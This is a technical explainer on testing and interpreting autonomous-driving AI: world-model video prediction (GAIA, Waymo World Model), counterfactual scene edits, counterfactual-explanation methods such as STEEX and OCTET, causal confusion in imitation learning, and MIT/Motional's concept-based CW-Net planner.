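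Finding rare events takes far more videos. If the model assigns a 1% chance to a child following the pedestrian into the road, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 videos will show it. The engineer would need about 300 videos for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Generating that many would be slow, because GAIA-1 takes longer to generate a video than the video lasts.

The variation between videos is also useful. The six pedestrians who step out might do so anywhere from one to three seconds after the start. On the braking path, the car is 12 m from the pedestrian at one second and 5 m away at three. An engineer can use these differences to work out how often the planned path leaves enough room, which is closer to what a safety review needs than a list of hazards.

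The 30% is the probability in the model as Wayve runs it. Wayve changes the odds by dropping the unlikely codes and by deliberately giving unusual weather, steering and speeds more weight in the training data than they have on the road.

Comparing the prediction with what then happened also takes many scenes, because one pedestrian staying put doesn't refute a forecast of a 30% chance of stepping out. An engineer could collect 200 scenes in which the model gave roughly that figure. The pedestrian should step out in about 60 of them, give or take 13. If only 20 did, the model's forecasts would be far too high. The engineer couldn't check "slowing because a pedestrian may step out" in this way, because "may" doesn't specify a probability.

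### What GAIA-2 lets an engineer control

Wayve announced GAIA-2 in March 2025. It can generate video for up to five cameras at once, at 448 by 960 pixels, and keep the views consistent, so a cyclist who leaves the front camera's view should appear in the side camera's. Russell, Hu and colleagues trained it on about 25 million two-second clips from the UK, the US and Germany (*GAIA-2*, 2025). That is roughly 14,000 hours of driving, about three times as much as GAIA-1 had.

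GAIA-2's tokenizer compresses video into latents made of continuous numbers, whereas GAIA-1 picked codes from a catalogue. Each latent token holds 64 numbers and covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames. Two seconds of video from five cameras takes 12,600 latent tokens, fewer than GAIA-1 needed for the images in four seconds of video from one camera. Russell and colleagues say continuous latents make motion smoother and reproduce the original video more accurately.

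The world model itself, which has 8.4 billion parameters, now uses diffusion to predict the latents. GAIA-1 used diffusion only to draw the pictures. In training, the developers mix the real future latents $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^{\tau} = \tau x + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

In this method, called flow matching, the network receives the mixture $x^{\tau}$ and learns to predict $x - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real future. For example, if a number's real value is 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4, then at $\tau = 0.25$ the mixture is −0.1 and the direction to learn is 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 leads from −0.1 to 0.8. To make a new video, GAIA-2 starts from pure noise at $\tau = 0$ and takes 50 steps, estimating the direction again at each one. Different starting noise gives a different future, so the arithmetic of the 20 videos still applies.

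GAIA-2 also has many more controls. An engineer can set the country, weather, time of day, speed limit, number of lanes and state of the traffic lights. The engineer places each of the other road users with a three-dimensional box that gives its position, size, direction and type. Russell and colleagues use these boxes to create sudden braking, risky overtaking and vehicles speeding through junctions.

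An engineer can use boxes to produce exactly the pedestrian crossing they want to test, but then the model is no longer predicting whether the pedestrian will cross. If the boxes move the pedestrian into the road at two seconds, the video shows what a crossing at that moment would look like, but not the probability the model assigns to it. To get the model's forecast, the engineer has to leave out the pedestrian's box and count how many of the generated videos still show the crossing.

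GAIA-2 can also take latents from one of Wayve's driving models and generate new scenes that match them. Given the latents from a real clip of overtaking, for instance, it generates other scenes of overtaking. Russell and colleagues use this to create more training data, but it also lets people look at part of what the driving model encoded.

### Changing only the car's action

Predicted video is most informative when an engineer generates two sets of videos from the same starting frames and changes only what the car does. Any systematic difference between the sets then comes from the action and from what the model has learned about actions.

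Hu and colleagues gave GAIA-1 steering commands that would take the car out of its lane, which the expert drivers in Wayve's training data don't do. Starting from one clip and keeping the speed constant, they made the car steer left, sharply left, right and sharply right. The predicted view shifted correctly, with the road and buildings in the right places. In another run, they made the car steer right, which in Britain means towards oncoming traffic, and the model predicted that an oncoming vehicle would swerve to avoid a collision.

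These examples show that GAIA-1 had learned what a road looks like, how the view changes with steering, and that other drivers react. But they are only a few selected examples, so they don't show how often the oncoming vehicle swerves in its predictions, or how often a real driver would manage to.

Russell and colleagues repeated the test with GAIA-2. They set a rightward curve but left the speed open. In the resulting video, the car slowed as it veered into oncoming traffic, and the oncoming vehicle swerved. GAIA-2 predicted the slowing itself, presumably because it had learned that cars turning sharply tend to slow down. An engineer who wants to know the effect of steering alone therefore has to fix the speed too. When the speed was high and the curve strong, GAIA-2 showed the car driving off the road into fields or forests.

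*Does the Action Matter?* measures how much a forecast depends on the action, using small networks that predict a map of labels, such as road, car and person, instead of full video. It compares networks that receive the action, given as the car's speed and rate of turning, with a network that doesn't. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, adding the action raised accuracy about half a second ahead from 57.0 to 59.5, on a scale where 100 means perfect overlap between the predicted and actual regions. When the same trained network received the same past frames but the action from an unrelated drive, accuracy fell to 36.3.

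The large drop shows that the action mattered a great deal, although the small gain alone would suggest that it hardly did. A car's recent motion largely reveals what it will do next, so a network can forecast ordinary driving well without being given the action. Forecast accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a world model can predict what would happen if the car did something else.

How the action enters the network also matters. One version added the action to the input as extra channels, and another used it to rescale the network's features at every layer. The two were about equally accurate, but giving them the wrong action reduced the second version's accuracy 1.6 times as much as the first's. GAIA-2 feeds in the action much as the second version does, and Russell and colleagues found that this followed the action more accurately than the alternative they tried. Their reported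 measurements cover picture quality, motion and how well road users match their boxes, but not how strongly the video depends on the car's action.

Even strong dependence can be misleading. In the van scene, suppose the engineer makes 200 videos in which the car brakes and 200 in which it holds a steady 5 m per second. The pedestrian steps out in 60 of the braking videos and 20 of the steady-speed videos. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

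The model may have learned that the car's action affects pedestrians, who wait when a car doesn't slow down. But it may also be working backwards from braking to its likely cause. The human drivers it learned from often brake because they have noticed that someone is about to step out. Braking is therefore evidence of a pedestrian in the training data, and the model may produce more pedestrians whenever the car brakes.

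Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, express the difference in the notation of causal inference. With $H$ for the past frames, $a$ for the action and $Y$ for the future video, training teaches the model

$$p(Y \mid H, a)$$

which describes what follows when a driver chose $a$. The engineer wants

$$p(Y \mid H, \mathrm{do}(a))$$

which describes what follows if someone makes the car do $a$, whatever the driver saw. The two are equal only if the driver's choice carried no information about the scene beyond what the past frames already show.

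GAIA-2 can work backwards from a car's motion to a scene that would explain it. When Russell and colleagues gave it no images and only a speed that fell to zero, it generated a London taxi for the car to slow down behind. Given a car starting from rest, it generated a traffic light turning green. This is helpful for making test scenes, but an engineer asking about the consequences of an action could mistake its cause for one of them.

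The timing offers a partial check. If the pedestrians start walking before the car has visibly slowed, the braking can't have encouraged them. This check is especially worthwhile with GAIA-2, which receives the whole sequence of actions at once, so braking planned for the third second can influence what appears in the first. GAIA-1 predicts each frame from earlier actions only, so later braking can't affect earlier frames, although braking can still suggest that the driver saw something.

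A better check is to compare the predictions with a simulator that can restart the same scene. *BranchDrive* (2026) runs each starting scene in the CARLA simulator several times, with a different action each time, and stores what happened. If pedestrians in CARLA stay put regardless of the car's speed, a world model that makes them step out more often when the car brakes has learned the wrong connection. Because CARLA's pedestrians are programmed, this check can expose errors in a world model but can't prove that the model is right about real streets.

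### From predictions to safety tests

Developers now use world models mainly to test driving systems. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026) explains why with the example of Baidu, which runs robotaxis in 28 cities. Baidu tests each new version of its driving model on the road for more than 700,000 km, with a safety operator, before it carries passengers. Replaying recorded drives in a simulator is cheaper, but the other road users in a recording can't react. If a new version changes lanes a second earlier than the old one did, the cars around it still follow their recorded paths, and the scene is no longer realistic.

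A world model can generate the reactions. Wayve built GAIA-3 for this purpose and released it in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the model has 15 billion parameters and learned from ten times as much data as GAIA-2. It can create dangerous variations of a scene and show the same scene as a different vehicle's cameras would record it. Wayve says that in early studies, results in GAIA-3 closely matched results on real roads, and that it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate world models for safety evaluation.

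The Waymo World Model followed in February 2026. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings. Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of video, so Waymo can simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road even if its cars have never encountered one. Waymo then trained the model further to generate lidar data (distance measurements from laser scans) as well as camera images, because its cars use both.

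Engineers can control the simulation by specifying the car's driving actions, rearranging the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or describing the weather and time of day in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded at that spot.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging these systems. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with its announcement. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Realistic images don't fill this gap, because a video could look perfect even if its pedestrians behaved unrealistically, for example by always waiting for cars to pass.

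The technology has kept improving. In October 2026 Google DeepMind released Genie 4, the successor to the model underneath Waymo's simulator. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists more natural human motion among the model's advances, which would matter for simulating pedestrians. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. In November Baidu presented its own world model, Apollo World, which is meant to simulate complete trips in which other road users respond to the car.

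### Replaying a drive with a different manoeuvre

Waymo also uses its world model to revisit recorded drives. If the car gave way to someone, engineers can rerun the scene with the car going ahead, to see whether it could safely have driven more confidently. They can also send the car down a different route. Waymo says that older methods, which reconstruct a scene from the recorded images, break down visually when the new route is too far from the original, because they have no images of what lies there. A world model can generate the missing parts.

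Zhang and colleagues show that a world model can mislead an accident investigator who uses it to see what would have happened if a car had been driven differently. In their example, a red car emerges from a side street, and they ask what the camera would have recorded if the car carrying it had accelerated. Driving world models normally receive only the frames from before the change, plus the new action. Nothing in those frames shows that a red car is coming, so the model may generate a convincing video of an empty side street.

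The van scene has the same problem. Suppose the recording shows the car braking and the pedestrian stepping out after two seconds. An investigator wants to know what would have happened at a steady 5 m per second, which would bring the car to the pedestrian after 3.4 seconds. If the model gives a 30% chance of a crossing at that speed, the pedestrian will stay on the kerb in about 70% of the replays. The investigator could watch one of these and conclude that driving on would have been safe, even though the pedestrian stepped out in the recording.

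With $F^{+}$ for the part of the recording after the change, Zhang and colleagues write the two questions as

$$p(Y \mid H, a') \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^{+})$$

where $a'$ is the new action. The first asks what might follow if a car in this position did $a'$. The second asks what would have followed on this particular occasion, given everything that the recording shows. An engineer who wants to know which consequences a model has learned should ask the first. An investigator needs the second.

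Zhang and colleagues tested two world models of different types on scenes from CARLA, where they could rerun each scene with the new action to get the true outcome. Both models failed to reproduce that outcome when given only the earlier frames. The researchers then added a step that needs no further training. It estimates the distance to everything in the recorded frames, works out how those things would look from the car's new position, and places them in the video, so the world model fills in only the rest. The added step recovered much of what the direct predictions had lost.

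The method assumes that other road users do exactly what they did in the recording. Zhang and colleagues limit it to roughly the first second after the change, before people have had time to react. Beyond that, keeping the pedestrian on the recorded path preserves the event but rules out any reaction to the faster car. The world model can generate the pedestrian's movement instead, which allows a reaction, but then the event may not happen. If the faster car would have had a view past the van sooner, the model also has to generate whatever the recording never showed there.

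## The case for changing the scene and watching the response

An engineer can edit the scene to test any driving model, because all of them take in images and output a trajectory. Questioning a model in words works only if it produces text, and watching its predictions works only if it produces video. Editing the scene doesn't require retraining the model or adding an output, and the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model's descriptions of itself.

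An edit can also establish a cause, which is hard to do with people. A researcher who wonders whether a pedestrian made a human driver slow down can't send the driver back to the same moment with the pedestrian gone. An engineer can run a network on the same moment as often as they like. Given the same input and the same random numbers, it produces the same trajectory every time, so if the path changes after an edit, the edit changed it. In the van scene, the pedestrian's pixels therefore accounted for the whole 6 m gap between the ends of the two paths. (Alpamayo 1 and some other models build each path from random noise, so the engineer has to reuse the same noise or average over many runs.)

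It takes more than one edit to find out which feature of the pedestrian mattered. If the engineer replaces the pedestrian with a litter bin of the same height and the car still brakes, the model may be reacting to any upright object at the kerb. Turning the pedestrian to face away from the road would test whether the model uses the direction they are facing.

### Learning the wrong cause from good driving

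In recorded driving, many things accompany braking without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network could match the recorded driver almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. It would drive badly on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake.

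*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and also turns on the light. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded moments the driver brakes in 100, and that the light is on in 95 of those and in 5 others. Then

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95$$

If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would take no notice and would brake about as often as usual:

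$$p(\text{brake} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{light on})) = 0.10$$

A network that had learned to rely on the light would brake about 95% of the time in both cases. A tester can distinguish this network from one that responds to the road by switching the light on, but not by using the recordings.

The dashboard light is an illustration. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts at simple control tasks and Atari games, and gave some networks the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this was a small symbol on the screen. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's recorded moves better than the other networks, but scored worse when they played.

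de Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results from driving in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance when it drove. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.49 on average against 3.38, although the number varied widely between runs.

Motion priors expose most driving models to the same "copycat" problem, and researchers are still working on remedies. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, guides a network towards the real causes during training by using records of where human demonstrators looked. Once a model is trained, an engineer can edit the scene to find out whether it learned the wrong cause.

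### Searching for the smallest change that flips a decision

An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the wrong thing can change it in the scene and watch how the model responds. If they have no suspicion, they can have a computer search for a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest meaningful change to an input that changes the output. Zablocki gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that they would have got the loan if they had earned $500 more a month and paid three months of credit card bills on time.

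Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples. These are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network's output changes. A search for the smallest change in the pixels could therefore turn "stop" into "go" with a faint pattern from which the engineer would learn nothing about the road. Browne and Swift argue that meaning separates explanations from adversarial examples, so a useful search has to make changes that people can recognise.

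Researchers therefore search the latents of an image generator, which turns any reasonable set of latents into a realistic picture. With $z^q$ for the latents of the original image, $G$ for the generator, $M$ for the model and $y$ for the decision the engineer wants to see, the search looks for the latents $z$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(z)),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}(z, z^q)$$

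The decision loss is low when the model gives decision $y$ a high probability $p$, and usually equals $-\log p$. The distance term penalises moving away from the original image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose the model outputs "stop" in the van scene and the engineer wants to know what would change this to "go". Darkening the van raises the probability of "go" to 0.6 and moves the latents by 0.2, while removing the pedestrian raises it to 0.9 and moves the latents by 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the totals are 0.57 for the van and 0.41 for the pedestrian, so the search selects removing the pedestrian. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 0.71 and 1.11, so it selects darkening the van. The "smallest" change therefore depends on $\lambda$ and on how the generator measures distance.

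The search also needs the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in the input. An outsider who can only feed in images and see the resulting trajectories can make individual edits to the images but can't run this kind of search.

### What the search is allowed to change

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of search to street scenes. It divides an image into 20 categories, such as road, car and traffic light, and gives each category its own latents for appearance. The search keeps every object in place and changes only how things look, so it can turn a traffic light green or switch off a car's brake lights, but it can't move a pedestrian. The engineer can also restrict the search to chosen categories.

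Jacob and colleagues used STEEX to explain a classifier that looks at one image and chooses between "move forward" and "stop or slow down". STEEX mostly changed traffic lights and the brake lights of cars ahead, as one would hope. But turning a traffic light green could also switch the decision to "move forward" while a stopped car was blocking the way. In other scenes, a red or green gleam on a building was enough to flip the decision, which few engineers would have thought to ask about.

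STEEX flipped more than 99.5% of decisions for each of the five classifiers that Jacob and colleagues tested, four of which judged faces. Its search optimises for flipping decisions, so this isn't strong evidence that its explanations are right. A better test uses a model whose reasons are already known. Jacob and colleagues trained three networks to judge whether a face was young, one seeing only the top of the picture, one only the middle and one only the bottom. STEEX changed hats and hair more for the top network than for the other two, noses, glasses and eyes more for the middle one, and necks, necklaces and clothes more for the bottom one.

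Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, removed the restriction on moving things. Their generator represents a street as 40 "blobs", each corresponding roughly to one object. Five numbers give a blob's position, size, proportions and rotation, and a longer list gives its appearance. If the size falls to zero, the object disappears, so the search can add and delete objects as well as move them. The distance term is

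$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{k=1}^{40} \lVert \phi_k - \phi_k^q \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k - \psi_k^q \rVert_1$$

where $\phi_k$ is the position and shape of blob $k$, $\psi_k$ is its appearance, and $q$ marks the original values. OCTET adds up the absolute differences, while STEEX squares them first. Suppose the search could flip a decision by changing one object by 1.0 or four objects by 0.4 each. Squaring makes the four small changes cheaper (0.64 against 1.0), while absolute differences make the single change cheaper (1.0 against 1.6). An edit to one object is much easier to interpret. STEEX also tends to alter every car in the image when only one of them matters, because all cars share the same latents.

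Zemni and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. They trained a classifier to judge whether the car could turn right, with a deliberate flaw that let cars on the left also affect its answer. Twenty people studied images with the classifier's decisions and OCTET's edited versions, and another twenty saw only the images and decisions. Both groups then predicted the classifier's decisions on new images. The group that had seen the edits was right 70% of the time, against 52.5% for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0028$). When describing how the classifier worked, thirteen of the twenty people who had seen the edits mentioned the left side, compared with none in the other group.

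This is better evidence than ratings of how convincing an explanation sounds, because the participants had to predict what the classifier would do. Still, seven people missed the flaw despite seeing the evidence. Zablocki's later system, GIFT, automates the step they found difficult. A vision-language model describes the differences between many original and edited images, and a language model uses the descriptions to suggest general explanations, such as "dense traffic in the left lane". GIFT then uses an image editor to add or remove the suspected cause and measures how often the decision changes. According to Zablocki, GIFT raised detection of the flaw from 65% to 100%.

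Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object that an engineer who chooses what the search may change could leave out the thing that matters most. SAFE starts from a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image influenced the decision, and trains a generator to make its changes there. With $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the edited one and $s$ for the saliency map, its training includes the penalty

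$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}} = \lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - s) \rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Changing a pixel by 0.5 costs 0.05 if its saliency is 0.9, but 0.45 if its saliency is 0.1. SAFE flipped 93.8% of decisions, while two similar generators without the penalty managed about 55%.

Samadi and colleagues also report more realistic images than STEEX or OCTET produced, but they took the figures for those methods from the earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods under the same conditions. A bigger concern is SAFE's reliance on a saliency map, because Zemni and colleagues warn that such maps can behave like edge detectors, highlighting outlines regardless of what the model uses. If the map had missed the gleam on the building, the penalty would have made SAFE less likely to change it.

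All three methods explained yes-or-no classifiers, whereas a driving model outputs a path. An engineer can adapt the search by changing the decision loss, as Zemni and colleagues did to explain a network that marks the drivable part of the road. For the van scene, the loss could be $(x_4 - 20)^2$, where $x_4$ is the car's position in metres after four seconds. The search would then look for the smallest change that makes the car drive on at a steady speed.

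### Editing the scene with a typed instruction

Engineers can now edit a scene by describing the change to an image generator. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited scenes this way to test a world-action model that represents each camera frame with only 16 tokens. They wanted to know whether those tokens encode things that matter for driving or mostly general appearance.

They picked 400 daytime frames with a vehicle 5 to 30 m ahead in the same lane and 400 with nothing close ahead. An image generator removed the vehicle from each frame in the first set and added a pedestrian to the road in each frame in the second. It also made a night version and a heavy-rain version of each frame in the first set. This gave 400 pairs of images in each of four categories.

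Two people checked every edited image to confirm that the change was complete, that the road, other road users and viewpoint had stayed the same, and that the picture looked like a photograph without noticeable flaws. The researchers regenerated or replaced any pair that failed, which was 1.82% of the first attempts, or about 29 of 1,600.

They measured the effect as the distance the latents moved, relative to their original length:

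$$S = \frac{\lVert z' - z \rVert_2}{\lVert z \rVert_2}$$

Removing a vehicle or adding a pedestrian moved SparseWAM's latents by 0.736 on average, and changing the scene to night or rain moved them by 0.520, a ratio of 1.41. For DINOv2, the general-purpose image network underlying SparseWAM's encoder, the same changes gave 0.297 and 0.692, a ratio of 0.43. Training the encoder to plan and to score trajectories made it more sensitive to road users than to lighting and weather.

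These figures describe only the encoder. Yang and colleagues did not measure how the planned paths changed after the edits, and latents can move a long way in a direction that has no effect on the path. A careful driver also slows down in rain because wet roads lengthen braking distances, so an encoder that barely registered rain would be missing useful information.

Testing the planned path takes more editing because SparseWAM plans from two frames, the present one and one from a second earlier. If the engineer removes the vehicle from only the present frame, it vanishes between the two frames. For models with several cameras and longer histories, the engineer has to edit all the images consistently.

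Video editing tools such as *LangDriveCTRL* (He, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2025) can help with this. It first rebuilds a recorded drive in three dimensions, with a fixed background and a separate model of each moving object. Deleting an object from the reconstruction removes it from every frame. The tool can also change an object's movements, so an engineer could make the pedestrian step out a second earlier.

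### Asking about a red light and making it red

An engineer could simply ask a VLA, "What would you do if the light were red?" Almost any model that has learned from ordinary text will answer that it would stop. With $o$ for the original images and $o'$ for the same images with a red light painted in, asking runs the model on

$$(o,\ \text{"suppose the light is red"})$$

and editing runs it on $o'$ alone. The question tests whether the model knows the rule. The edit tests whether it detects a small red light in the images and lets that affect the path. A model could know the rule perfectly and still drive through the light because it didn't recognise the red.

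*CausalDriveBench* (2026) narrows the gap by requiring a trajectory as well as an answer. In one of its questions, a car is travelling at 5.86 m/s and a truck is parked on the other side of the road. The question is whether the car could have kept going without steering if the truck had drifted half a lane towards the centre line. The model must answer yes or no and give the car's position at three moments over the next 1.5 seconds. If it answers "no" but its path continues straight ahead, the two outputs disagree. But the truck's drift is described only in the question and not shown in the images, so the path is also a response to words. To test whether the model would detect a drifting truck, the engineer has to change the truck's position in the scene itself.

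Questions can also be about what would happen if the car acted differently. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated a large set of such questions from the nuScenes driving dataset in *OmniDrive*. They grouped recorded paths into types such as stopping, accelerating and turning left, and then simulated these manoeuvres in each scene. A program checked each simulated path against the labelled objects, road edges and traffic lights. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, judged whether the paths followed rules that the labels didn't cover, and turned the results into questions and answers. One question is what could happen if the driver accelerated and turned left, and the answer warns of oncoming traffic.

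Without information about the car's own motion, training on this data cut the model's average collision rate in open-loop tests from 3.22% to 1.90%, but its distance from the human path only fell from 2.43 m to 2.34 m. Giving the model information about the car's motion cut that distance to 0.40 m, which fits the concern that motion priors can account for most of a good score.

The answers in Wang and colleagues' paper describe what would happen in the scene, and a program can check many of them. But a model that correctly predicts a collision on the left may still be going straight for another reason, such as having gone straight for the last two seconds. Removing the oncoming traffic and asking the model for a new path would directly test whether the traffic was the reason.

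### When an edit misleads

An edit is good evidence only if it changes only what the engineer meant to change. Generators often leave visible artefacts, such as a blurred patch where the pedestrian stood, and the model may react to the patch. The engineer can test for this with a sham edit, which in the van scene could mean using the same tool to remove a litter bin of similar size from a place where it shouldn't affect the driving. If removing the pedestrian moves the end of the path by 6 m and removing the bin moves it by 0.5 m, artefacts are unlikely to explain much of the effect. If removing the bin moves it by 5 m, artefacts could explain most of the effect, so the pedestrian edit isn't good evidence.

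An image generator may slightly alter the whole picture when it edits one corner, and adversarial examples show that a network can respond to patterns too faint for people to see. Human reviewers, like those Yang and colleagues used, can't rule out such artefacts. An engineer can reduce the risk by pasting the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area. OCTET has a related safeguard. Before editing an image, it rebuilds the original with its generator and adjusts the result to preserve the features that the classifier uses, so that the rebuilt image gets the same decision as the original.

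Leftover shadows cause the opposite error. If the pedestrian is removed but their shadow still lies across the road, the model may keep braking because of the shadow, and the engineer may conclude that the pedestrian had no effect on the braking. Reviewers need to check that the edit removed shadows and reflections as well as the object. Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions doesn't always solve this, because the shadow may have become part of the fixed background. A simulator that recalculates the lighting removes the shadow along with the pedestrian.

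Many edits change more than one thing. In one of Zablocki's image pairs, the important difference is that parked cars have appeared on both sides of the road, but the automatic description lists nine differences, including closer buildings, a darker sky and a brighter dashboard. In one of SAFE's examples, the pedestrian and a yellow vehicle both fade and a street sign becomes a green traffic light. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* argues that combined changes like these hide what caused the new output, and proposes editing a separate representation of each object.

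Testing the changes one at a time usually shows which one affected the model's decision. When STEEX turned a traffic light green and also switched off a car's brake lights, Jacob and colleagues reran the search on the traffic light alone and found that this was enough to change the decision. Editing tools can also check their own output. LangDriveCTRL uses a vision-language model to review each inserted vehicle. In one example, the first version of a taxi was missing its roof light, the second was too bright, and the third passed.

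An edit can be technically perfect and still produce a scene the model would never meet. Any training set will have few pedestrians walking down the middle of an empty fast road, so the model's reaction to one may reveal little about how it treats pedestrians at a kerb. He et al. reject edited movements that cause collisions or take vehicles off the road. It also helps to remove pedestrians from some scenes and add them to similar scenes that had none. If both edits change the path by about the same amount, the change is less likely to be a reaction to an odd-looking scene.

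Redundant causes are harder to deal with, because even a perfect edit can miss them. Suppose another driving model slows down for either a pedestrian or a parked van:

| Pedestrian | Van | Position after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 14 m |
| Removed | Present | 14 m |
| Present | Removed | 14 m |
| Removed | Removed | 20 m |

Removing either object alone has no effect, but removing both does, so an engineer who made only single edits would conclude that neither mattered. A scene with eight objects has 256 combinations to test, though only 28 pairs. A search like OCTET's can find such combinations without trying them all, because it keeps changing objects until the decision flips.

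The car's own motion can be a redundant cause too. If either the pedestrian or the car's recent slowing is enough to make the model brake, it will still brake when the pedestrian is removed. The engineer should therefore repeat the edit with the motion priors set to a steady 5 m/s. If the car then brakes with the pedestrian present and drives on without them, the model responds to the pedestrian, and the recent slowing had hidden that response.

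## The case for reading the network's internal states

A safety driver doesn't have time to edit a scene. To decide whether to take over, the driver would need to know the planner's reason while the planner was still acting on it.

Some researchers therefore want to read the reason for a path directly from the network's latents, since whatever influences the path has to pass through them. They point out that a sentence or a predicted video is an extra output, and a network can produce a convincing one without using it to drive. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an engineer at the robotaxi company Motional argues that natural-language explanations may be understandable without being accurate. Editing the scene does test the driving, but it shows only that the path responded, not what the network computed in between.

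Latents are hard to interpret because they have no labels. Engineers can rebuild the network so that its decision has to pass through quantities that people have already named, or they can leave it unchanged and search its latents for patterns that people can name.

### Scoring paths by named concepts

MIT and Motional developed CW-Net (short for "concept-wrapper network"), which rebuilds the last part of a planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

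The original planner compares candidate trajectories. For each one, the network turns the scene and the candidate into latents, and a final layer turns the latents into a score called a reward. The car follows the trajectory with the highest reward. CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new parts. The first is a concept classifier, which turns the latents into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second is a new reward layer that receives only those scores. With $s$ for the scene, $\tau$ for a candidate trajectory and $h$ for the part of the network that produces the latents, the original reward is

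$$R(\tau) = r\big(h(s,\tau)\big)$$

and CW-Net's is

$$R(\tau) = g\big(c(h(s,\tau))\big)$$

where $r$ is the old reward layer, $c$ is the concept classifier and $g$ is the new reward layer. Since $g$ never receives the latents themselves, nothing can affect the choice of path without first changing a concept score.

Suppose a much simplified version has only two concepts, "approaching pedestrian" and "making progress". Its reward is the progress score minus twice the pedestrian score. In the van scene, it might compare two paths like this:

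| Path | Approaching pedestrian | Making progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, reaching 14 m | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Steady, reaching 20 m | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The car brakes, but if an engineer sets both pedestrian scores to zero, the rewards become 0.7 and 1.0, and the car drives on. This counterfactual edit inside the network needs no image generator, so it leaves no blurred patch or leftover shadow.

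According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the developers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts and designed it to copy the decisions of existing planners. Tomov says its driving performance differed from that of leading planners by less than 1% in benchmarks, although forcing a network to decide through a short list of human concepts might be expected to make it drive worse.

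But two networks can drive alike for different reasons, and CW-Net's concept scores explain CW-Net's own choices. If a company kept the original planner in its cars and used CW-Net only to explain that planner's choices, the explanations would again come from a separate system, though one that shares most of the planner's network.

The classifier also makes many mistakes. Kenny and colleagues report a recall of 77%, meaning that it detects 77% of the cases in which a concept is present, and a precision of 23%, meaning that 23% of its detections are correct. Suppose cyclists are close by in 100 of 10,000 scenes. At those rates, the classifier would flag 77 of them, along with about 258 scenes that have no cyclist nearby. About three out of four detections would be wrong, partly because nearby cyclists are rare in this example. The classifier would wrongly flag only 2.6% of the 9,900 scenes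 without one.

However, precision measures whether a reported concept fits the scene. An engineer looking for faults in a planner also wants to know when the planner acts on something that isn't there, and every such report counts as an error under this measure.

### Three tests on a real car

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in one of Motional's cars, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and a display showing the concept scores. The planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, so there were flaws that the explanations could help identify. MIT News reports that the tests took place on a private track, while Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas.

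One test, involving parked cars, used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and its scores did not affect the car's behavior. The display could therefore show what the planner's latents contained, but this test supports a weaker claim than the other two, because a network can encode that a parked car is nearby without using that information.

In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped. This counterfactual edit, made on a real road, ruled out the cone but didn't reveal another cause. The display showed that the planner was responding as if there were a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data and says the display's explanation helped the team predict the behavior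 and eventually resolve it.

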